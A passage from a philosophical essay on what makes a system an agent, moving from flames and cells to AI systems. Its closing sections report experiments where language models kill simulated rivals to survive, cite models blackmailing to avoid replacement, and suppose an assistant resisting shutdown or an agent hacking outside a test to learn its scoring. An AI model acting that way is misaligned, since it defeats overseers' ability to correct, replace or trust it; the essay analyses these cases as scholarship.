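Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. When an adaptive system's state comes close enough to the limit of what it can survive, the system distinguishes changes that lead toward the limit from changes that lead away, and acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. If the first cell shuts down most of its activity and cuts its loss to 1 unit a minute, it has 30 minutes instead of 6. The cell is still in danger, but adaptivity gives a sense in which it has done better than it would have by carrying on as before.

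An observer can also estimate how long a candle will burn. With a centimetre of wax left, it might have twenty minutes, and a draught that made it burn faster would shorten that time. In a sense, then, conditions can be better or worse for the candle. But nothing in the flame registers the draught as a threat or responds to it as one. Di Paolo claims that the standard belongs to the system only if the system itself can detect, at least in some circumstances, how it is doing by that standard.

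One might object that a standard can apply to an organism that can't detect its own failure. A mouse can't sense a dose of radiation, but the dose is surely bad for it. The qualification "in some circumstances" helps here, because a system can be adaptive without responding to every threat. The mouse regulates its food, water and temperature and avoids the threats it can detect, and radiation damages the same body that it regulates in these ways. It seems reasonable to extend the standard to radiation on that basis, although this means that the ability to detect a harm isn't what makes it a harm. It is more accurate to say that adaptivity lets a system *act on* a standard than that it creates one.

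### Further conditions

Other theorists have also concluded that a self-maintaining system needs something more to be an agent, but they disagree about what. Barandiaran restates the three conditions he proposed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009, which are that an agent has to be an individual, be the source of its interaction with the environment, and follow a norm of its own. Theorists of biological autonomy emphasise control over what passes between a system and its surroundings. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) requires anticipation. The table applies each of these conditions to four systems.

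| System | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | A norm of its own? | Controls its exchanges? | Anticipates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Weakly | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Hurricane | Weakly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Self-moving droplet | Weakly | Partly | Doubtful | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a simple way |

Barandiaran grants that a tornado has the beginnings of a self and is, to an extent, the source of what it does. Its shape is not imposed from outside and helps to sustain the flow that produces it, and it can flatten a house, which the same air could not have done an hour earlier. But when the temperature and pressure around it change, the tornado disappears, and it can do nothing to prevent this. The rolling cells in a heated liquid are even more limited. Each molecule contributes to the pattern in the same way, so there are no separate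 parts that could take on different jobs.

A chemical network can have such parts because its molecules differ in shape and therefore in what they react with. Barandiaran's example is a protocell with three reactions:

A → B + W  
B → C + M  
C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the rest. Together, the reactions turn one A and one F into two As, one W and one M, so each round produces an extra A and a piece of membrane.

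Barandiaran argues that these reactions must run at certain rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the membrane contains 10,000 molecules of M and loses 1% of them each minute. B must supply 100 a minute to keep it at that size. If B supplies only 80, the membrane shrinks toward 8,000 molecules, where losses and supply balance. But if enclosing the contents takes at least 9,000, the protocell breaks apart before the membrane shrinks that far, so B must supply at least 90 a minute. The membrane must also let in food fast enough to keep the reactions going but slowly enough that the protocell doesn't swell and burst.

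A flame also needs vapour at some minimum rate to stay alight, and we can calculate that rate, so having a minimum rate doesn't distinguish the protocell from a flame. A better reason to distinguish them is that several different parts of the protocell each contribute, and one of them, the membrane, controls the protocell's interactions with its environment. Barandiaran offers this control as the simplest candidate for an action, although he finds action easier to recognise in a cell that swims to where there is more food.

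The droplet is the hardest of the four to classify. It moves itself, which changes the chemicals it meets, so it is partly the source of its interaction with the water. Egbert's simulated droplet went to different places depending on which ingredient it was short of. But it also went where its reaction ran faster, even when this used up its fuel sooner. If it has a norm, the norm is for a fast reaction rather than a lasting one, and that kind of norm doesn't come from self-maintenance.

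Theorists of autonomy count a self-producing system's functions as agency only if they govern its exchanges with the world. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, a plant bending toward the light and a rabbit looking for food all qualify. A cell repairing its own DNA is maintaining itself, but it doesn't qualify because the repair is internal. Similarly, the constraints in the pond whose plants, snails and bacteria maintain one another might form a closed set without making the pond an agent, if no part of it has the function of managing its exchanges with its surroundings. Some of these theorists think control over exchanges is enough, while others count only systems that can also change how they exercise that control when conditions threaten them, as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires.

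A flame draws in air, and a hurricane draws in moisture, but neither contains anything that regulates the supply. A stronger updraught pulls in more. In a bacterium, proteins in the membrane admit some molecules and not others, and the cell makes more or fewer of these proteins depending on its surroundings.

### Anticipation, and goals without agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson criticize writers for using "agency" to mean several different properties, and they distinguish four. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent if it uses some anticipatory structure of its own to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings, based on what may happen next. It is open-ended if it can change the variables and norms that determine what will count as viable for it in the future.

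Under this scheme, a system could have goals without being an agent, so someone who is sure that storms aren't agents could still accept that they have some kind of goal. But López-Díaz and Gershenson are wary of attributing goals to every system that settles into some state. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurring behaviour, but that the norms for their persistence have different origins. They also don't present the four properties as stages that every system goes through in order.

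They think anticipation arises from self-production itself. The constraints in a cell wear out and are replaced at different rates, so what the cell makes now has to serve conditions that don't exist yet. For example, a membrane needs new lipids before it leaks. This is true, but it may not be enough for anticipation. The melted wax around a wick will also serve the flame a few seconds from now, but the flame doesn't anticipate anything. To anticipate, a system needs a present state that stands in for a future condition and could turn out to be wrong.

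Bacteria meet this stricter requirement in at least one case. As *E. coli* moves through the gut, it usually encounters the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose. In some strains, lactose switches on genes for digesting maltose, so the cell starts preparing before the maltose arrives. If no maltose comes, the cell has wasted the proteins. This response evolved, and no individual cell worked it out. It is a modest kind of foresight that storms and droplets lack.

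Requiring anticipation also has a drawback, because it would exclude a cell that turned away from poison only on contact, with no earlier warning. Such a cell would be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense and would control its exchanges with the world, so it seems odd to deny that it was doing something. Anticipation makes an agent more capable, but the case for requiring it is weaker than the case for requiring adaptivity.

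### Accepting that storms are agents

Not everyone regards the hurricane as a counterexample. Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, calls an entity autonomous to the extent that it shapes how outside forces affect it. He defines an autonomous entity as a self-perpetuating region of low entropy that organises the energy flowing through it as a dissipative structure does. A hurricane fits this definition because the heat from its moist air maintains the pressure difference that draws in more moist air. Abbott accepts "agent" as another word for an autonomous entity.

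The definition also covers social systems. Abbott discusses the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. He distinguishes the ship as a static heap of timber from the ship together with the people who repair it. The second is an autonomous entity because it uses energy and materials from the surrounding society to maintain itself, even as its planks and workers are replaced.

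He even counts most machines that use energy, although the energy flowing through a machine has almost nothing to do with its continued existence. Its frame would last just as well with the power off, whereas a storm uses some of its energy to remain a storm. He also notes that natural autonomous entities other than plants obtain their own energy, while artificial ones don't. Many organisms go further than storms by taking in energy as food, storing it and to some extent choosing when to use it.

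The pinned stick isn't an objection to Abbott's view, because he doesn't rely on the second premise. He deliberately leaves goals, beliefs and plans out of his notion of an agent, and he never claims that warm water is good for a hurricane. His usage is coherent, and it is useful for comparing how storms, cells and companies persist. But it gives us no way to judge whether an agent has failed. By his definition, a hurricane that dies over land and one that lasts for two weeks are both agents for as long as they exist, and neither is more successful than the other.

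Others attribute goals to more systems. Mossio and Bich allow flames and storms a minimal purpose if they turn out to constrain themselves, and CLEA attribute the goal of survival to self-maintaining chemical networks from the start. The best reason for this is that living things came from lifeless chemistry, presumably by small steps, and it would be strange if goals appeared all at once. Barandiaran agrees that the boundary isn't sharp. He places severe thunderstorms and the chemical spots that feed and divide somewhere in between, since they have distinct parts and individual histories. But they last only a short time, adapt very little and soon lose whatever information they pick up.

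However, a property that arose gradually need not have been there from the beginning. Birds' wings evolved in small steps from limbs that were useless for flying, and we don't say that the earliest of those limbs flew a little. Similarly, a flame may have some of what a goal requires, such as activity on which its existence depends, without having a goal even to a small degree.

### Is self-maintenance necessary?

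Some of the clearest cases of pursuing a goal end in the animal's death, and these would count as mistakes if having a goal meant working to stay in existence. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually can't pull out its barbed sting, so it tears itself open and dies. Pacific salmon swim upstream to their deaths. Both animals fail if the goal is their own survival, but the bee has driven off an intruder and the salmon has reached the place it was heading for.

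Defenders of the organisational account usually reply that the self-maintaining system is larger than the individual organism. A bee belongs to a colony that maintains itself, and it dies for the colony much as a skin cell dies to form the body's protective surface. Salmon have no colony, so defenders appeal to the lineage instead. They treat parent and offspring as stages of one organisation that maintains itself across generations, and they say spawning contributes to that organisation just as a heartbeat contributes to the life of a single fish.

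The reply works, but it separates the system that acts from the system that benefits. The salmon swims, and its lineage persists as a result. The reply also leaves us with two standards of success, the salmon's own survival and that of its lineage. Eating serves both when the salmon is young, but the last journey to spawn serves only the lineage, and we need a reason to put the lineage first. A mule has no descendants, so presumably only its own survival counts. Appealing to ever larger systems could also make almost any behaviour a success. Even dying in a net could count, because the salmon feeds a family that belongs to a self-maintaining society.

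A better reply distinguishes what a system needs in order to have goals from what those goals are for. A salmon can only swim upstream because it has spent years feeding, growing and repairing itself. On this view, self-maintenance makes the salmon able to have goals, but some of those goals may have nothing to do with its survival. The view also fits people, who climb dangerous mountains and go on hunger strike. But it means giving up the idea that a system's continued existence sets the standard for success in all its goals. A salmon that turned back to sea would live longer but fail to reach its spawning ground, so the standard for its journey has to come from something else, such as its evolutionary history or the way its behaviour is organised.

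A homing missile raises a different problem, because it doesn't maintain itself. It detects the heat of an aircraft's engines, corrects its course when the aircraft turns, and destroys itself when it succeeds. Bedau lists guided missiles among systems that really are goal-directed. In his view, their behaviour must benefit someone to count as goal-directed, but that doesn't have to be the missile. He says the same of the governor on a steam engine, which serves the people who use the engine.

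Supporters of self-maintenance can agree that the missile has a purpose but say that this purpose is derived. García-Valdecasas quotes the philosopher Peter Hacker, who holds that a thermostat has a function because people designed it to achieve some good. Missiles would likewise get their purposes from people, who maintain themselves. The missile's purpose would then require self-maintenance in the people who gave it that purpose, though not in the missile itself.

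The idea that a missile's purpose derives from its makers explains how the missile can fail. If it reliably steers toward decoy flares, its behaviour alone suggests that flares are its target, and only its makers' intentions make that an error. The idea explains the steering itself less well. An identical missile that came together by accident would follow the same aircraft through the same turns. It would tend toward a definite outcome, which it might or might not reach, even though it had no maker and did not maintain itself. Self-maintenance is therefore not necessary for goal-directed behaviour. Defenders of derived purpose can claim at most that it is necessary for a goal to be the system's own.

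Even that claim doesn't follow from the fact that the missile has makers. A farmer may breed and train a sheepdog entirely to herd sheep, and its herding serves the farmer's purpose. But the dog still has purposes of its own, such as getting food.

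## Which AI systems count as agents

Companies now sell many AI products as "agents". Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often use the word without assuming subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and sees a tension between this use and the philosophical one. The definitions in the earlier sections don't mention consciousness either, so we can apply them to machines without first deciding whether machines have minds.

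### Five systems

- A game-playing program. Its makers reward it for winning, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program so that moves that led to wins become more likely.
- A chat model. This is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust it until people rate its answers highly.
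- A language model with tools. The same kind of model runs in a loop in which it can search the web, run programs and leave notes for itself, and it works for hours on a task that someone has set.
- A program that copies itself, such as a worm that spreads from computer to computer.
- A robot that repairs itself. It recharges its own battery and replaces worn joints with spares from a shelf that people keep stocked.

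The table applies five of the earlier definitions to each system. Kauffman's definition requires an agent to reproduce and perform a work cycle. The last two columns use the three conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and Kenton's test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

| System | Goal-directed behaviour? | Kauffman's agent? | Closed constraints? | Individual, source and own norm? | Adjusts to new effects? |
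|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing program | Yes | No | No | No | While it is learning |
| Chat model | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Language model with tools | Yes | No | No | Partly the source | Yes |
| Self-copying program | Hardly | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Self-repairing robot | Yes | No | Partly | Doubtful | Depends on its program |

A chess program can reach checkmate from many positions against an opponent who tries to prevent it. Suppose the rules change so that whoever gives checkmate loses. If training continues, the program learns to avoid checkmate. If training has ended, it keeps giving checkmate and losing, much as a thermostat connected to a cooler makes a cold room colder. So on Kenton's test, the agent may be the program together with its training procedure.

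A chat model will try another explanation if the user didn't follow the last one, which is a kind of persistence. But it does nothing until somebody writes to it, so the user supplies much of the persistence. A language model with tools needs less help, because when a command fails, it can read the error message and try a different command.

A computer worm reproduces, and a work cycle takes place while it runs, because electricity repeatedly changes the state of the processor's switches and then returns them to their earlier state. But the processor performs that cycle, and the processor doesn't reproduce. We could count the worm and the computer as one system, but that system doesn't reproduce either, because the worm doesn't make new computers.

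The "perhaps" under closure refers to a pair of programs that each restart the other when it stops. Each program channels the process that restores the other without being used up, so the pair seems to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, as the two DNA hexamers do. This is stronger evidence that the definition is too easy to meet than that the programs resemble an organism.

### The case that no present AI system is an agent

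Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no AI system is an agent and that none built on today's principles will become one. His argument comes down to this:

1. An agent sets its own goals.
2. Only a system that produces and maintains itself can set its own goals.
3. No present AI system produces and maintains itself.

Therefore, no present AI system is an agent.

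The claim that present AI systems are not agents is the easiest to defend. In a cell, enzymes read the genome and the genome specifies the enzymes, so the cell's "software" and "hardware" make each other. Engineers design computers to keep software and hardware separate, so that one machine can run any program. We can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works, and it spends no energy maintaining itself. Putting the program in a robot doesn't change this, because people still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

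Jaeger accepts that a computer can simulate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, worked out how a pattern could reproduce itself on a grid of squares that change by fixed rules. But a simulated metabolism doesn't repair the computer it runs on.

The meaning of "sets its own goals" is less clear. A bacterium never chose to stay alive. Jaeger says that nobody told it to, but the same can be true of a goal that a program picks up in training. Suppose the makers of a boat-racing game reward a program for points, and it learns to circle the same bonus for ever instead of finishing the race, though nobody told it to. We could trace the circling to the reward, but we could equally trace the bacterium's behaviour to natural selection. The difference has to be that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive.

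The argument therefore rests mainly on the second premise. The example of the missile that came together by accident showed that self-maintenance isn't necessary for goal-directed behaviour, and is at most necessary for a goal to be the system's own. Jaeger defends the premise by saying that an algorithm can't want or need anything, because it isn't alive. He may be right about needs, but salmon and mountaineers pursue goals that their survival doesn't require. His argument gives good reason to think that present AI systems have no needs of their own, but much less reason to think that they don't act.

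Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach the same conclusion and hold that only cells have minimal agency. They ask whether an AI or its creator would judge the success of the AI's actions. They also point out that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames arise anew. This distinguishes organisms from flames, but a computer worm also comes from an earlier worm, so descent can't be what machines lack.

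### Uses that nobody listed

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base a different argument on affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer. A brick, for example, can hold a door open, crack a nut or weigh down a tarpaulin. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, that algorithms therefore can't deal with them, and that only organisms can exploit new ones. They conclude that the present algorithmic approach can't produce artificial general intelligence.

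Roli and colleagues argue that no algorithm could find all the uses of an object because those uses can't be completely listed, but this inference is weak. A program that knows bricks are heavy and hard might work out that one would crack a nut, even if nobody had listed that use. Organisms don't have a complete list either. Roli and colleagues need to show that there are some uses that no algorithm could find. Even if they are right, their conclusion is about general intelligence rather than agency, since a bacterium that never finds a new use for anything is still an agent on Kauffman's own account.

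In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter disputes the claim that an AI system's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. The commenter argues that a language model's gigabytes of "weights", the numbers that training has adjusted, are such a history. A model's past does shape what it does, but a separate training procedure set the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas a cell's own activity keeps rebuilding the cell.

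### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions from Barandiaran's earlier work to language models in more detail. They find it hard even to identify the individual. It might be the text the model is processing, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the operations are for, but none of these produces or sustains itself.

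Barandiaran and Almendros also find no norm that belongs to the model. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the error in its predictions, but the formula that measures this error and the correct answers it uses come from outside the model. They add that a model can often find its mistakes when asked, but never does so otherwise. This no longer seems right, since they report that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models. Their main point still holds, because developers also supplied the standard that these models use to check themselves.

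The remaining condition is that the system be the source of its interactions. A language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare its operation to something rolling downhill. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so its own output partly determines what it does next. Adding notes, plans and tools increases this effect, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model with them partly meets the condition.

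They compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he is doing. The man plainly acts, which suggests that a system can lack internal memory and still be an agent. On their view, the model differs from him in lacking an identity that its activity sustains.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't think this identity has to be metabolic. A network of habits can also sustain itself and set standards that go beyond staying alive. For example, a philosopher's habits of reading and writing lead her to write, and writing maintains those habits. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have such a network, but their claim is about how these models work and leaves open whether some other machine could have one.

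### Agency without life or understanding

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks it is a mistake to require life or mind for agency. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, describes AI as a new form of agency in which acting no longer requires an agent "to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything" (quoted in a reply by van Lier). *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture notice from Moritz College of Law, gives solving problems and shaping outcomes as examples of such agency.

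Barandiaran and Almendros take Floridi's notion of agency to have two parts, the ability to do certain things and the autonomy to do them without outside control. They object that this notion is too broad. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown against it by the wind isn't, and not every machine output is an action either. The objection is fair, because a hurricane can also do many things without anyone controlling it.

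A defender of Floridi could add Kenton's test and define agency as acting effectively, without step-by-step control, in ways that adjust to the effects. This definition includes a language model with tools, which changes its method when a command stops working, and excludes a hurricane, which wouldn't change course if its path led to cold water. Other model-relative definitions already classify many language models with tools as agents. The definition doesn't imply that the goal is the system's own, but Floridi doesn't need it to.

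### Self-maintenance without cells

One could also hold that an agent must maintain itself but need not be biological. Jaeger leaves some room for this view. He says that to be an agent, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals. That would take a computer architecture that could have such goals, a kind of computing that doesn't separate software from hardware, and much more flexible materials than we have now. He doubts that anyone will overcome these obstacles soon, if at all, but they don't imply that the hardware must consist of proteins and lipids.

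Soto and Sonnenschein disagree, arguing that a hammer can be made of many materials, while an organism's functions can't be separated from the particular molecules it is made of. This is true of the organisms we know, but it doesn't show that other materials couldn't maintain one another. López-Díaz and Gershenson more cautiously treat inner purpose as one sign among several, not enough by itself to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

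Some engineers already try to build machines that look after themselves. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes that a machine should keep internal quantities, such as its charge and temperature, within a workable range. One way is to give it the reward

r = r_task − λc,

where r_task is the reward for the task, c is the cost of straying outside the range, and λ is the weight placed on that cost. Suppose a job earns a robot 10 points but overheats its motor, at a cost of 3. If λ is 2, doing the job is worth 4 points and the robot does it. If λ is 5, the job is worth −5 and the robot lets the motor cool instead. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at a task from making up for serious internal damage, but it does so only if the designer makes λ or the cost large enough.

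The designer also chooses the temperature range in which the robot keeps its motor. If that range is wrong, the robot will keep the motor at a temperature that slowly ruins it. A self-repairing robot therefore maintains itself only if the conditions it keeps help it last.

The robot that fits spare joints meets this requirement in part, since it would soon stop working without recharging and repair. Both the robot and a rabbit depend on things they didn't make, but the rabbit builds its own tissue from grass, whereas the robot installs finished joints from a factory. If a robot could make all its parts from raw materials, including the parts that make the others, only a requirement that agents be biological would exclude it.

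### Characters that can run out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which eight language models, in versions from 2024 and 2025, controlled characters on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while a food source supplied 50. A character that ran out of energy died. Characters could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The models received these rules but no instruction to survive.

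In one experiment, two characters stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages and reported spreads fit six trials per model, so 83.3% means five trials out of six.

As a control, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o then attacked in one trial out of six. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three trials. With so few trials, a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

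Masumori and Ikegami think the fall in GPT-4o's attacks may point to a genuine survival instinct that appears when the danger seems real. But the sentence may have just led the model to continue a different kind of story. People also stop defending themselves when they learn that a danger is pretend, so this control can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Whatever the explanation, the attacks do nothing to maintain the language model. When a character dies, the model remains on the company's servers, unchanged. We could treat the character as the system, but its energy is a number in the researchers' program. A useful control would keep the word "die" but return the character unharmed one step later, and give the model a chance to learn this before the test. If the model still killed to avoid a harmless "death", it would be responding to the word rather than the consequence.

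Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. A model can therefore reproduce the way people protect their lives without having a life that its own activity sustains, though this origin doesn't make the behaviour unreal or harmless.

### Agents with a budget

The stakes were less fictional in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memory, social media accounts and a means of payment. Each use of the model cost money, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead. The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to keep itself going, so from 9 May the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the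 first money that any of the agents had earned on its own.

The agents could save money by sleeping. At first the software woke sami every five minutes, even at night, and these wakings used most of the daily budget. If each waking cost three cents, the total would be $8.64 a day, compared with 72 cents for waking once an hour. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that slept longer whenever money was short would resemble a bacterium that becomes dormant without food. However, Masumori and colleagues give no figures showing whether the agents' intervals depended on their budgets.

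The agents also became more active without prompting, but the researchers had changed their instructions. In late April they deleted a rule against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Messages sent when no one else had written in the previous 15 minutes then became much more common. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from the agents' own development. They had no control group, they kept altering the software, and the agents sometimes came across descriptions of the project.

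One control would be to give identical agents the same budget but call them assistants. Another would be to tell the agents that their money was running out when it wasn't. If their behaviour followed the description and not the budget, that would suggest they were acting out a role they had learned from human writing.

One result counts against a strong survival drive. Masumori and colleagues found that a model good at solving problems people give it is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving problems whose solutions would help it persist. Training on human text may have taught the models more about how people talk about survival than about how to survive. Earning money online was also difficult because many sites require a phone number or proof that the user is human.

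In this experiment, the best candidate for self-maintenance is sami's files, not the language model. Each time sami wakes, the model reads a description of who sami is and how sami should act, which it can rewrite for the next waking. The files shape the behaviour that produces later files, much as the philosopher's habits lead her to keep them up. But people supply the computer, the electricity and nearly all the money, and Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

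### Staying on to finish the job

A system may preserve itself as a means to another goal. Suppose an AI assistant has to complete one task a day for 30 days, and someone plans to switch it off after day 10. Shutdown would leave 20 tasks undone, so the assistant has a reason to prevent it, even if its makers never mentioned survival. That reason disappears once the work is finished. If the assistant's goal is for the tasks to get done, and not to do them itself, the reason also disappears when a replacement would do the remaining tasks equally well.

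Self-maintenance doesn't depend on having a task to perform. A bacterium that stops making enzymes and membrane soon ceases to exist, even if something else takes over its work. A chat model, by contrast, can sit unused on a disk for a year and still be the same model. An AI system can therefore resist shutdown as a means to an assigned goal without maintaining itself in the way a bacterium does.

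Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami shows how hard it is to identify the motive. They told the models to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as lethal, three of those seven complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

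Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival before the task. But a dead character can't collect treasure, so a model pursuing only the treasure might also have avoided the poison. Even the models that always complied got less than half as far on average as the safe route allowed. A better experiment would use a poison that takes effect only after the character has delivered the treasure. A model pursuing only the task would then go ahead, while one that valued the character's survival for its own sake would have a reason to refuse.

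Masumori and colleagues cite research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. A model might do this to finish its task, or it might be imitating characters in human stories who fight for their lives. Neither explanation would show that the model maintains itself.

### Why the definition matters

Jaeger concludes from his argument that an AI is extremely unlikely to run free outside the environment its makers prepared. This doesn't follow, because a program can leave its intended environment without building its own hardware. For example, a language model with tools that has to score well on a test might break into a computer outside the test to find out how the scoring works. To predict such behavior, we need to know what a system is trying to achieve and what it can do, not whether it makes its own parts. *Agency in Humans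 and AI* (2026) accordingly distinguishes kinds and levels of agency when it considers the risks of AI systems.

Responsibility doesn't depend on self-maintenance in any simple way either. We can hold people responsible for an AI system without denying that it is an agent, as we hold owners responsible for their dogs. Soto and Sonnenschein attribute any harm that AI causes entirely to the people who design and use it, but that doesn't show that AI systems aren't agents.

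Self-maintenance matters more to whether an AI system has interests of its own. If interests come from needs, switching off a chat model deprives it of nothing, because it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. If they come from consciousness, self-maintenance doesn't settle the matter, and if having goals is enough, a language model with tools might already have interests. If needs are the source, we would also have to decide which system we mean. Deleting sami's files would end whatever had been maintaining itself through them, but the language model sami ran on would go on answering users as before.
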